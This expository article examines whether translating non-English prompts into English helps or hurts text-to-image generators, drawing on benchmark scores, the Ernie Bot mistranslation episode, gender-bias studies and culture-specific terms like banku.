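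Another trial shows which mistakes the adapter can filter out. The team took a Chinese prompt for an open laptop on a table and added roses to all 12 of its English translations, and roses appeared in the picture. In similar trials where only some translations contained the extra detail, it rarely appeared. An occasional mistake may therefore do little harm, but one that appears in every translation can still reach the image. All 12 translations come from a single translator, which may well mistranslate an ambiguous word the same way each time.

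*Boosting Text-To-Image Generation via Multilingual Prompting in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) applies a related idea to newer systems that handle both text and images. It presents using many different prompts mainly as a way to get more varied pictures.

### How much a translation can afford to lose

For newer generators, published scores at least show how much quality translation could lose before it does no better than prompting in the native language. Derakhshani and colleagues tested NeoBabel and several other generators, including BLIP3-o, on m-DPG, a set of long descriptive prompts that they had translated from English into five languages. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the image matches the prompt. BLIP3-o comes in two sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

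| Generator | English | French | Dutch | Chinese | Persian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Janus Pro | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BLIP3-o 4B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| BLIP3-o 8B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| NeoBabel | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Let $A_{\text{en}}$ be a generator's score on the English prompts, $A_{\ell}$ the score of the direct route in language $\ell$, and $\delta$ the amount by which translating into English lowers the score. The translation route scores $A_{\text{en}} - \delta$, so it wins when

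$$\delta < A_{\text{en}} - A_{\ell}$$

For BLIP3-o 8B in Hindi, the right-hand side is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so translating Hindi prompts helps this generator as long as the translation loss is below 0.30. A user could also switch to NeoBabel, which scores 0.63 when prompted directly in Hindi. Translating for BLIP3-o beats that option only if the loss is below 0.17. The table gives these break-even losses for all five languages.

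| Comparison | French | Dutch | Chinese | Persian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o 8B with translation, against BLIP3-o 8B direct | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| BLIP3-o 8B with translation, against NeoBabel direct | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| NeoBabel with translation, against NeoBabel direct | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

These numbers are differences between published scores, not the results of an experiment. Derakhshani and colleagues gave every generator in the comparison native-language prompts, so the table doesn't show what BLIP3-o would have scored with translated ones.

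Still, 0.30 is a large margin. Translation errors would have to cut BLIP3-o's English score by more than a third before a Hindi speaker would do better prompting in Hindi, and a competent translator is unlikely to make such serious errors in a plain description of a bottle or a cat. For ordinary prompts, then, translating almost certainly helps BLIP3-o in Hindi and Persian, and probably in the other three languages too.

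The comparison with NeoBabel is closer. In French, translating would lose its advantage if it lowered BLIP3-o's score by 0.10, or one eighth of its English score. A good modern translator might well keep the loss below that, in which case translation plus an English-centred generator would beat a generator built for six languages. The last row of the table shows that NeoBabel itself does better in English than in Hindi, so even its users might get better images by translating a Hindi prompt first.

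The University of Amsterdam's *An inclusive AI image generator for non-English speakers* (2026) describes competing models as translating prompts into English first, and NeoBabel as easily outperforming them in the five languages other than English. NeoBabel did score clearly higher, but the competing models in that comparison received untranslated prompts.

The calculation assumes ordinary descriptive prompts. Like the caption of the small kitchen, the m-DPG prompts began in English, so they are easy to translate back. Translation mistakes in the test prompts can also distort the margins, because a badly translated Hindi prompt lowers the direct score and makes translating back into English look more useful than it is. The m-DPG team had people check and correct the translations, but Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024) found such mistakes in the Spanish, Japanese and Chinese word lists of another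 benchmark, CoCo-CroLa.

The same subtraction works for the alignment scores that Gheorghe and colleagues measured. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 in Hindi, a translation could lose up to 19.7 of the 27.1 points and still be worthwhile. In French it could lose only 2.0, so a French speaker has much less to gain and could easily end up worse off. The margin also shrinks when developers improve the encoder. Gheorghe and colleagues cut it from 20.1 points to 3.1 for Hindi by adjusting PixArt-Sigma's text encoder.

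### Newer evidence on the loss itself

None of these margins measures how much a translation loses. *CTA-Flux* describes translating first as inadequate for complex prompts. That may well be right for a line of Chinese poetry, but it seems too strong as a general claim, since many prompts list objects, colours and positions, which translators handle well.

*CulturALL* (2026) directly measures the effect of translation on language models, which answer in text. It tests them in 14 languages on practical tasks that depend on local culture. With the tasks translated into English, accuracy was 36.40%, 8.08% lower than with the original wording. The paper hypothesizes that the original language reflects the cultural context, which translation can weaken or remove. Earlier research, however, had found that language models did better in English because they were more proficient in it.

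The two findings are compatible. Translating loses some information but lets the model work in its strongest language. As models improve in other languages, that benefit shrinks while the loss remains. The same could happen in image generation now that many generators use large language models as text encoders. But answering a question about a local custom differs from drawing a picture, and an image model may ignore subtleties that a language model would use. So the 8.08% can't stand in for $\delta$ in the calculation above.

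The translators in the 2023 experiment are also out of date. Its four systems translated one sentence at a time, with no instruction about what the translation was for. A large language model can be told that the text is an image prompt and asked to keep every object and leave local names as they are. This ought to reduce the loss, though a language model may also add details that the user never mentioned. A repeat of the experiment could use such a translator, a current diffusion model and prompts from native speakers, and score each image against its own prompt. Its results would be far more useful to today's users than the FIDs of a small GAN.

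### Time, memory and training

The methods also differ in when they require computation. The training times below are from the 2023 experiment, which used eight graphics processors, and don't include the 75 hours needed to train the English generator.

| Method | Extra training per language | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Translate Test | none | one translation |
| Zero-Shot Transfer | none | none |
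| Translate Train | 75 hours | none |
| Ensemble Adapter | 7 hours | up to 12 translations, each of which the text encoder must also process |

With Translate Train, training for ten languages would take 750 hours. Li, Chang and colleagues estimate that each full training run emits 56 to 67 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 5 to 6 kg for an adapter. Translate Test avoids all this training but adds a translation step to every prompt.

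Derakhshani and colleagues argue that this extra work is substantial, claiming that NeoBabel runs 2.8 times faster than a translation pipeline and needs 59% less memory. Their project page lists "computational overhead" among the drawbacks of translating but gives no timing or memory measurements.

Suppose the pipeline consists of a translator and a generator as fast and as large as NeoBabel. If the pipeline takes 2.8 times as long as NeoBabel, as claimed, translation must take 1.8 times as long as making the image. If NeoBabel needs 59% less memory, the pipeline needs about 2.4 times as much. Since NeoBabel has 2 billion parameters, the translator would have about 2.9 billion.

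A translator of that size is realistic, because specialised translation models with 1 to 8 billion parameters can now match a general language model with 70 billion. The speed is plausible only in some circumstances. A translator generates its output one token at a time, so a prompt as long as those in m-DPG, often a whole paragraph, takes much longer to translate than "a small kitchen with a low ceiling". With short prompts or a slow image generator, translation would take a much smaller share of the total time.

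Skipping translation also saves a smaller share of the time when a user wants several images, because the service translates the prompt only once. If translation takes 1.8 times as long as generating one image, translating first makes generating four images in a row take 1.45 times as long (5.8 units of time instead of 4). The translator's share of memory likewise depends on the generator. Adding a 2.9-billion-parameter translator to FLUX.2, whose text encoder alone has 24 billion parameters, would increase the total parameter count by at most 12%. A service can also run the translator on a separate machine.

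At the other extreme, mLAFITE generated images so quickly that translating the prompts could easily have taken longer. Li, Chang and colleagues needed about four minutes to score an adapted model on 30,000 images, or roughly 125 images per second across the eight processors. That time excludes translation and text encoding.

Translation adds very little to the running cost when prompt revision already produces English, as in Imagen and DALL-E 3, because the language model rewrites the prompt anyway.

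Prompting directly in the native language has its own drawbacks, although they are easier to overlook. A multilingual text encoder can be large. mCLIP's has 560 million parameters, over twelve times as many as the part of mLAFITE that generates the image. A multilingual generator also has to learn each language before anyone can prompt in it. To cover six languages with NeoBabel, Derakhshani and colleagues expanded their training data from 39 million to 124 million pairs of images and captions. A service that translates first can accept any language its translator supports without retraining the generator.

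## Wrong words: errors that the translation step adds

An average translation loss of 0.05 probably means that most images come out fine and a few show the wrong thing altogether because a single word was mistranslated into English. It could also mean that every image matches its prompt slightly less well, but that is less likely.

### When a clear word becomes ambiguous

This can happen even if the translator makes no mistake. Chinese has different words for the lifting machine, 起重机, and the bird, 鹤. English uses "crane" for both, so two different prompts become the same English text, and the generator has no information about which one the user wrote. A better translator could avoid turning the Basque *sabai* into "loft", but "crane" is already a correct translation of both Chinese words.

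A human reader can usually tell from the surrounding text whether "crane" means the bird or the machine, but a prompt may have no surrounding text. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022), which examines early diffusion models, argues that the text encoder represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its meanings. Given "a bat", the image model may then draw both the animal and the wooden club, since a picture has room for both. A system that translates "a bat" into French has to pick one French word, and it may pick the wrong one.

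*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) measured how often translating a prompt into English adds an unintended meaning to the image. It used short Russian prompts that were clear in Russian but became ambiguous in English, covering 37 meanings of 17 English words. 50% of the images showed a meaning that was not in the Russian prompt.

That is about what one would expect if the generator were guessing. Suppose that each image shows exactly one meaning and that the generator gets only the English word. If the word has $k$ meanings, the generator draws meaning $j$ with some probability $p_j$, whichever meaning the user wanted. The chances of error, added up over all the meanings of the word, are

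$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} (1 - p_j) = k - 1$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. For 17 words with 37 meanings, the expected error rate is (37 − 17)/37, or 54%, no matter which meanings the generator prefers. The calculation is rough, since some images show two meanings or none. Still, it suggests that very little information about the intended meaning survived the translation. The 50% applies only to words chosen for their ambiguity, of course, and most prompts contain few of these.

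### Ernie Bot and the country that became a bird

In March 2023, Chinese internet users found this kind of error in Ernie Bot, a chatbot that could also make images, which the search company Baidu had launched on 16 March. *Chinese search giant Baidu defends AI research capabilities* (Feng, 2023), in the South China Morning Post, reports that users who asked in Chinese for the country Turkey got a picture of a turkey, and those who asked for a lifting crane got the bird. The Chinese words for Turkey (土耳其) and the turkey (火鸡) share no characters. *Baidu’s AI Image Generation Is a Literal Meme Machine* (Li, 2023) describes a similar case in which the Chinese term for a computer bus, the channel that carries data inside the machine, produced a picture of the vehicle.

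Many users concluded that Ernie Bot was translating their prompts into English. Liu Dake, an art influencer, asked whether Baidu simply passed the English text to a foreign generator such as Stable Diffusion. Another test used *yi keyi douzi*, a phrase that makes no sense in Chinese but translates word for word as "one can bean". According to TechNode, an influencer claimed that the bot responded with an image of a can of beans.

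Baidu responded on 23 March that it had developed Ernie Bot entirely itself and that the images came from its own model, ERNIE-ViLG. This addresses the accusation that it used a foreign generator, but a company can also translate prompts into English for its own generator. By noon that day, the bot could tell the two kinds of crane apart and no longer confused Turkey the country with the bird. A prompt for Turkey now produced a hot-air balloon and a young Turkish girl.

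English could also have entered the system earlier, through the training captions, even if Baidu translated no prompts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (*ERNIE-ViLG*, 2021) trained the first version of Baidu's generator on 145 million images with Chinese text. About 15 million of these had English captions, which the team translated into Chinese with Baidu Translate. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (*ERNIE-ViLG 2.0*, 2022) trained the next version on 170 million image-text pairs and translated the English captions in the same way. Those captions came from public collections such as LAION, a set of images and captions gathered from the web. *ERNIE-ViL 2.0* (2022), about a Baidu model that matches images with text, also reports machine-translating the captions of some 400 million images into Chinese.

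Suppose one of those images was a photograph of a bird captioned "Crane at sunset". If the translator chose 起重机, the Chinese word for the machine, the generator was trained on a picture of a bird with the wrong label. With enough mistakes like this, it would draw birds for 起重机 even when prompted directly in Chinese.

The pictures of birds fit both explanations, since each involves translating "crane" or "Turkey" without enough context. The explanations differ only in when the translation happened and in which direction. Liu also complained that Ernie Bot drew white people unless the prompt gave a nationality, but training on any large collection of images from the English-language web would have that effect, whatever language the prompts were in.

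Baidu's generator reportedly drew a can of beans for the prompt *yi keyi douzi*. *Keyi* means "to be able to", and its only connection with a tin is the English word "can". Training captions containing the same confusion must be rare, so this picture is probably the best evidence that Baidu translated prompts when users submitted them. But it is a single unverified picture, and a generator that understood only *douzi*, "beans", might have drawn a can anyway.

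The training data also pose a problem for the caption explanation. The first ERNIE-ViLG was trained on roughly 60 million Baidu image searches, each paired with a picture the user clicked. People who search for 土耳其 mostly want the country. Mistranslated captions would have had to outweigh these examples, but translated captions of any kind made up only about a tenth of the data. Adding LAION may have raised that share in the second version.

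The quick fix is weak evidence about whether the service translated prompts. Training ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 took 18 days on 320 graphics processors, so Baidu almost certainly didn't retrain it overnight. It more likely changed how the service handled certain prompts, for instance by adding a few descriptive words to them. Such a patch would work with or without translation.

Some of the most popular examples don't show that a prompt was translated into English, because a generator reading it in Chinese could have made the same mistakes. One user entered an idiom that literally means "monkey year, horse month", roughly "a time that will never come", and got a monkey, a horse and a moon. This confusion began in the Chinese text, because the character 月 means both "month" and "moon", while English has separate words. A generator could also mistake a computer mouse for the animal in Chinese, because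 the word for the device, 鼠标, contains the character for the animal.

According to The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023), Ernie "appears to translate prompts into English". The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. English entered the process at some stage, but the pictures don't establish which one.

### What happens to capital letters

If Liu was right about Stable Diffusion, even a careful translator couldn't have used a capital letter to show that the word meant the country, because CLIP's tokeniser converts all text to lower case before splitting it into tokens. In the *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, a copy of this tokeniser for web developers, encoding "HELLO" and then decoding it gives "hello". OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, also converts text to lower case by default.

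"Turkey" and "turkey" thus become the same token, and the text encoder can distinguish them only by the words around them. "A street in Turkey" will probably be fine, but "Turkey" alone may well produce a bird or a roast dinner. "China" and "china" have the same problem, as do "Polish" and "polish". Even if a Chinese prompt for a shelf of Polish plates is translated perfectly, CLIP processes it as "a shelf of polish plates".

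T5 and most of the large language models that newer generators use as encoders keep capitals, so the loss of capitals mainly affects older generators and those that still rely on CLIP. Keeping capitals wouldn't have helped with the crane.

### Dishes, names and missing words

Systems often get idioms and dish names wrong when they take them word by word. *Hong shao shizi tou* is a dish of large pork meatballs braised in gravy, and *shizi tou* means "lion's head", after the shape of the meatballs. Ernie Bot drew a red lion's head in flames. The flames probably came from *shao*, which can mean "burn" as well as "braise". Here too, a direct reading of the Chinese could have had the same result. But an encoder that gets 狮子头 might have learned from photographs that this is food, while a system that gets the literal translation "lion's head" will almost certainly draw a lion.

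Brand names can also turn into ordinary words. Li shows Ernie Bot's picture of an iPhone, which contains a smartphone and a separate apple. CLIP adds to this problem by lower-casing text, so its encoder receives the company name Apple as "apple".

Missing words are harder to spot because the English can still read well without them. If a translator drops *txiki* ("small") from the Basque kitchen prompt, someone who sees only the English would not suspect an error, and the picture will look right except for the size of the kitchen. In a more drastic case, the rambling translation from German in the Ensemble Adapter experiment lost both the dog and its colour.

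Short prompts make all these errors more likely, because a translator uses the rest of the sentence to choose between meanings. "Crane" by itself could mean a bird or a machine, but a crane lifting steel beams above a building site must be a machine. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* expanded the Russian prompts before translating them to supply this missing context, and the share of images with a wrong meaning fell from 50% to 22%.

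The order of these two steps matters. While the prompt is still in Russian, the word has only one meaning, so a rewriter can add details that fit it. After translation, the rewriter has only the ambiguous English word to work from. It might expand "crane" into a description of a bird standing in a misty marsh, which would leave the generator no chance of producing the machine by luck. Even when expansion picks the right meaning, it adds details the user didn't ask for, such as steel beams.

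### When a woman doctor becomes a doctor

Grammatical gender can also disappear in an English translation. German *Doktorin* means a woman doctor. The usual English translation, "doctor", doesn't specify gender, so the generator draws whatever it usually draws for doctors, and a user who asked for a woman may get a man.

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how generators treat these forms. Its benchmark, MAGBIG, contains prompts for portraits of people described by one of 20 adjectives or 150 occupations. The team wrote the prompts in English and translated them into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, and native speakers corrected the translations. Five multilingual generators made 100 images for each prompt, more than 1.8 million in total.

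The occupation prompts come in four types, because "student" has several possible translations in a language like German.

| Type of prompt | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (masculine form, where the language has one) | *Student* | Strong gender bias in all five generators |
| Feminine | *Studentin* | Almost only women |
| Gender star (German only) | Student\*in | Slightly less bias than with direct or indirect prompts |
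| Indirect | "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" | Less bias on average, but still a lot |

German and the other four languages in MAGBIG with gendered nouns use the masculine form both for men and for people whose gender is unknown. The gender star joins the masculine and feminine forms to include everyone.

To measure bias, Friedrich and colleagues had an image classifier label each face as male or female. If $P(x)$ is the share of one gender among the images for prompt $x$, the score is the average distance from an even split over all prompts $X$:

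$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \left| P(x) - 0.5 \right|$$

The score is 0 if every prompt yields equal numbers of men and women, and 0.5 if every prompt yields only one gender. Choosing the gender in each of 100 images by coin toss would give about 0.04. All five generators scored well above chance in the languages they were trained on. The team chose the even split as its standard, and the classifier recognises only two genders.

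The feminine prompts matter most for translation. They produced images of almost only women, even for occupations that people associate with men, so prompting in the native language preserves gender when the generator knows the language. Friedrich and colleagues didn't test translating the prompts into English. But if a translator turns the feminine form into the plain English noun, the user gets the same images as anyone else who types that noun. For "accountant", MultiFusion and AltDiffusion, two of the five generators, produced mostly white men. A simple solution is to translate the feminine form as "female accountant", which keeps the meaning. The team also put "female" before the English occupation so that the machine translators would produce feminine forms.

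Translating a masculine noun into English may bring the prompt closer to what the user meant. Given the same starting noise, one generator drew a woman for the English "lawyer" and a man for the masculine German equivalent. Someone who used the German word to mean a lawyer of any gender might prefer the English result. This doesn't hold in general, because bias varied across languages with no clear link to their grammar. The generators were biased even in Korean and Chinese, which have no grammatical gender, and MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both have gendered nouns.

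A low score can also mean that the generator failed to interpret the prompt. MultiFusion doesn't officially support Arabic or Japanese, and its images for them were close to random, so the mix of men and women was too. The images matched the prompts poorly, and for such unfamiliar languages it sometimes took thousands of attempts to get 100 visible faces.

The gender star shows how a new spelling can fail inside the encoder. The tokeniser splits the German *Jurist\*in*, "lawyer", into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending. The feminine *Juristin* has the same stem and ending, and the star between them seems to have little effect. Using the starred form could therefore change a man in the image into a woman, but rarely a woman into a man. In this case, the English translation, "lawyer", would keep the writer's meaning.

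Images from indirect prompts matched the intended occupation a little less closely, and the generators needed more attempts to produce 100 visible faces. For MultiFusion, the median number of attempts rose from 109 to 122. Many of the images showed someone at work in a detailed setting rather than a portrait showing mostly the face.

*Beyond Content* (2025) compares English prompts with prompts in languages that have grammatical gender, and shows how much the choice of language can change the result. The table shows the share of men in the images Flux generated for words that describe personal traits.

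| Language | Masculine words, English prompt | Masculine words, original language | Feminine words, English prompt | Feminine words, original language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 20% | 87% | 100% | 57% |
| German | 3% | 85% | 50% | 42% |
| Italian | 13% | 84% | 59% | 76% |
| Russian | 10% | 73% | 31% | 60% |

Masculine words produced far more men in all four languages than their English equivalents did. Feminine words had no consistent effect. In French they greatly reduced the share of men, while in Italian and Russian the share was higher than in English.

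Not all of this difference counts against English, because grammatical gender is sometimes only grammar. The German word *Person* is feminine whoever it refers to, and a user who writes it isn't asking for a woman. In such cases, prompting in the native language can add a gender the user didn't intend, and translating into English removes it. A good translator would have to keep the gender of *Doktorin* and ignore the gender of *Person*.

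### How far better translators help

Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2023, but researchers in the field don't consider it finished. The Conference on Machine Translation, which compares systems every year, subtitled its 2024 findings "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" and its 2025 findings "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites both reports, along with a 2025 report on automatic scoring whose subtitle begins "Linguistic diversity is challenging".

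General rankings are also a poor guide to the errors described here. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic scores may favour systems that generate several translations and keep the one that a quality model rates highest. Human ratings later replace this ranking, but even a human judge would give full marks to "crane" for 起重机 or "doctor" for *Doktorin*, since both are accurate. A system that ranks first in every language could therefore still send the generator an ambiguous word.

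A better translator therefore helps more with some errors than with others. Literal translations of dish names should mostly disappear in major languages, because large language models are trained on many recipes for dishes such as lion's head meatballs. Dropped words and wrong senses should become rarer too. These errors probably remain more common in languages with much less training text, such as Basque, where prompting directly in the language is also less likely to give a good result.

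Changing the translator's instructions does more to prevent ambiguous English words and lost gender than using a better translator. A service can tell a language model that it is translating an image prompt and ask it to write "construction crane" or "female doctor" where an ordinary translation would say "crane" or "doctor". The Russian experiment suggests that this helps a lot, though an unwanted meaning still appeared in more than a fifth of the images after expansion. Some of those errors may come from the image model, which can draw the more familiar kind of crane even when the English prompt clearly describes the other.

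## Terms that English has no word for

Adding "construction" to "crane" is enough to identify the machine, but English has no word for *gezellig*, the Dutch example that Derakhshani and colleagues use. Many dishes, garments and utensils also lack English names, although they can at least be photographed.

### Four ways to put such a term into English

A translator can keep the original word, replace it with a more general one, describe what it means, or substitute the nearest Western counterpart. Suppose one user asks in Dutch for *een gezellige kamer* (a *gezellig* room), and another asks in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, for a plate of banku. Banku is a soft, slightly sour dough of fermented maize and cassava that people shape into balls and eat with soup or fish.

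| Choice | The room | The dish | What the encoder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the word | "a gezellig room" | "a plate of banku" | a name it may never have learned |
| Use a general word | "a pleasant room" | "a plate of dumplings" | a familiar word that covers many other things |
| Describe it | "a warm, softly lit room with friends talking around a table" | "smooth, pale balls of maize and cassava dough with soup" | familiar words for visible features, without the name |
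| Substitute a counterpart | "a cosy room" | "a plate of polenta" | a familiar name for something else |

Keeping the original word avoids losing meaning in translation, but it helps only if the encoder has learned the word. *Gezellig* may work tolerably well, since the web has plenty of Dutch captions. *Banku* is much rarer, and a tokeniser might split it into "bank" and "u".

A general word is safer but vaguer. Given "a plate of dumplings", the generator will draw dumplings, but probably the kind most common in its training images, because the prompt no longer suggests Ghana.

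Replacing the term with a description works better for the dish than for the room. A translator can look up the dish's shape, colour and ingredients, but *gezellig* names a feeling, so the translator has to decide what that feeling looks like and who is in the room. If the translator describes a party, someone who wanted a picture of an empty living room for a furniture shop would get one with people in it.

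Substitution is probably the choice that users notice least. "Cosy" is the usual dictionary translation of *gezellig*, but a person alone under a blanket can be cosy, while *gezellig* usually involves company. Polenta might similarly replace another maize dish, but it is Italian and usually yellow. In both cases the English reads naturally and names something the generator can draw, so the picture may look excellent even if it doesn't show what the user meant.

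### A lost name or an unknown dish

If the plate of banku comes out wrong, the translation may have lost the name, or the generator may be unable to draw banku even when the prompt includes the name. A better translator fixes only the first problem. Writing a prompt directly in English with the name included, and checking the resulting image, helps tell the two apart.

In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) prompted an image generator for banku, adding more detail each time. The name alone, which is all a translator who faithfully kept the word would have supplied, produced a picture of a bank. Adding "Ghana" produced a man. The generator drew food only when the prompt also said that banku is a type of dumpling, and a Ghanaian who saw the picture said that it looked like a generic dumpling.

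The image model may still be able to draw the dish despite such a failure. It may have learned from photographs of banku whose captions used another name or script. Prompting with a description helps to check this. If the description produces the right picture, the model could already draw the dish and lacked only the link from its name.

Two kinds of pottery in *CuRe* show both outcomes. DALL-E 3 drew ceramic diyas, small Indian oil lamps, correctly and consistently. It got the details of a particular Greek amphora wrong, and there a fuller prompt helped. For a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, it drew things that didn't resemble pottery, and more information made no difference. (DALL-E 3 also rewrites prompts itself, so its encoder may have received more than Rege and colleagues typed.)

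### Missing objects in an early test of Chinese content

In *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2023) tried to measure this kind of failure across Chinese culture. They asked GPT-4 which mistakes an English-trained generator might make with the culture, then had it write English captions likely to provoke them. One of the five examples they started from was a portrait of a woman in a qipao, a close-fitting Chinese dress, holding a plate of hamburgers and fries. In each round, GPT-4 saw five existing captions and wrote five new ones. After removing repeats, the team had 9,889 captions, which make up the larger version of the C3 ("Challenging Cross-Cultural") benchmark. They used a random 500 of these for tests with human raters.

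Raters gave at least 3 points out of 5 to 57% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for C3, compared with 78% for ordinary photo captions from COCO, a standard collection. They gave the lowest score to 26.2% of the C3 images.

The images often lacked objects named in the caption. One image of a Chinese garden had no tea ceremony, and another had no arched bridge or lotus flowers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such objects in the training data. That is plausible for the tea ceremony but less convincing for bridges and lotus flowers, which have ordinary English names and appear in many photographs.

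Caption length may also explain the missing objects. C3 captions name 10.8 objects on average, compared with 3.7 in COCO captions, and a generator given three times as many objects will probably leave some out, whatever culture they belong to. A fairer comparison would use captions that name as many objects but describe, say, an English village fair. Raters also scored six aspects of each C3 image, and the presence of objects scored highest, at 3.66, while visual appeal scored lowest, at 3.06. Missing objects were a conspicuous failure, but these scores don't show that they were the worst one.

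Captions such as the one with the hamburgers add another difficulty, because generators struggle with unusual combinations whatever the culture. The version Liu and colleagues published in 2024 lists milder starting examples, in which the woman in the qipao holds a glass of wine. It reports the same number of captions and the same results, so it's unclear how much of C3 mixes Chinese and Western things.

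The team then tried to teach the generator what it lacked. They took a collection of 143 million images with Chinese captions, translated the captions into English by machine, and trained Stable Diffusion further on 300,000 of the pairs. Here a translator could lose a term before the generator ever saw it, so the team built a filter to find captions that had survived translation. One part of the filter runs an object detector on the photograph and checks whether the English caption still mentions what the detector found. With $o_k$ as the vector for the name of the $k$-th of $K$ detected objects, and $y_j$ as the vector for the $j$-th token of the translated caption, the score is

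$$A_{\text{object}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{j}\, \cos(o_k, y_j)$$

For each object, the formula finds the closest word in the translated caption, then averages these similarities. If the translator left out the teapot, no word is close to "tea pot" and the score falls. Two other terms in the formula compare the translation with the Chinese caption and with the image as a whole.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Objects present | Chinese style and context | Visual appeal |
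|---|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Trained on 300,000 random pairs | 4.27 | 4.22 | 3.65 |
| Trained on 300,000 filtered pairs | 4.74 | 4.71 | 3.92 |

More than half of the improvement in each column came from random pairs, so exposure to Chinese photographs mattered more than careful selection. Visual appeal rose almost as much as the other scores, which suggests the extra training improved the pictures generally, as well as supplying missing Chinese objects.

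The filter is also weak on culture-specific terms because an object detector uses only general names. For a hand-painted porcelain tea set from Jingdezhen, it returned "tea pot", "dining table", "potted plant" and "flower". A translation that replaced the name of a special kind of vessel with "tea pot" would pass this check easily, perhaps more easily than one that kept the name.

### How well generators draw things they have the name for

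C3 contains few terms that English lacks. *CuRe* is more relevant because it consists of 300 named things from 64 countries, with 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. Rege and colleagues collected the names from Wikimedia and left out ambiguous ones such as "damper", which is both an Australian bread and a device that reduces vibration. Three people from each country who said they identified with its culture rated the images from 1 to 5.

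| Generator | Could be found in the rater's country | Resembles four real photographs | Is probably the named thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.72 | 2.09 | 2.18 |
| FLUX.1 | 2.81 | 2.16 | 2.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.99 | 2.40 | 2.53 |

Every average is below the middle of the scale, even though the generators were given the names. The first column is the highest for all three generators, probably because a picture can look Ghanaian without showing banku.

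The scores also improved by only 0.26 to 0.36 points between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its much newer successor. On a public site where users vote between two images for the same prompt, the two generators' ratings imply that the newer one should win 93% of the time. Users there write detailed prompts and may vote for the more attractive picture, so a generator can improve greatly in general quality but only slightly at depicting particular things.

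Scores for individual items vary widely around the averages. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave FLUX.1's sombrero a perfect score for cultural fit and its toquilla, a straw hat from Ecuador, 0.17. Stable Diffusion 3.5 got 0.83 for omurice, a Japanese omelette with rice, and only 0.31 for chicken biryani. Biryani is well known, so raters may judge it more strictly, or the generator may have learned a simplified version of it.

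*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) presents a second test of this kind, CultDiff, which covers 50 landmarks, 50 garments and 50 dishes from each of ten countries. Each short prompt gives the item's name, country and general type, as in "An image of plov from Azerbaijani cuisine, realistic". Three people from each country compared the generated images with real photographs and rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely").

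FLUX.1's lowest average match scores were 1.54 for clothing (Ethiopia), 1.55 for food (South Korea) and 2.28 for landmarks (Azerbaijan). The United States and the United Kingdom had the highest averages in all three categories. The Ethiopian average falls between "not at all" and "slightly", even though the prompt identified the item as clothing from Ethiopia, so such labels are often not enough to produce a matching image.

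Bayramli and colleagues conclude that generators do better with countries that are well represented in training data. The rankings only partly support this. For resemblance to real photographs, South Korea ranked second of ten countries for landmarks but ninth for food with FLUX.1. China ranked last in all three categories with Stable Diffusion XL, although the study counts it as well represented. Ethiopia came fifth for landmarks with every generator. How well a generator depicts a country seems to depend a lot on the subject of the image.

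The raters themselves may explain some of this. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often two raters gave the same score and $P_e$ is how often they would have done so by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In CultDiff it ranged from 0.07 for the United States to 0.17 for South Korea. This measure is harsh, since it treats scores of 4 and 5 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5, but the values are still very low. And because only Chinese raters judged Chinese items, three strict people could have put China at the bottom. *CuRe* has the same limitation.

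Neither test involved a translator, so the low scores come from the generators. FLUX.1 gets 2.25 points for drawing the named thing when the name is in the prompt, so a flawless translation that only keeps the name will get about the same. These generators were released between 2022 and 2024, however, and current ones may well know more of these names.

### Keeping the name and adding a short description

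A translator can also combine the original name with a description, as in "banku, a type of Ghanaian dumpling". This takes little effort and lets the generator use whatever it has learned about either one. In the *CuRe* example, the combined wording changed the picture from a bank to a plate of food.

It also produced the generic dumpling, probably because the encoder had learned "dumpling" well and "banku" badly, so the familiar word supplied nearly all the detail. The label is part of the problem, since most photographs of dumplings show a wrapper with a filling, while banku is plain dough. A description has to include what distinguishes the thing from a typical member of its category, so "smooth, pale balls of maize and cassava dough, served with soup" should work better than "dumpling". Even then, the generator might draw bread rolls, because a short list of features fits many objects.

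If a generator keeps drawing banks when the prompt says "banku", it may be better to leave out the name and only describe the dish. A name that the generator already draws correctly, such as "sombrero", needs no description, and replacing it with "a wide-brimmed Mexican hat" might produce a less exact image.

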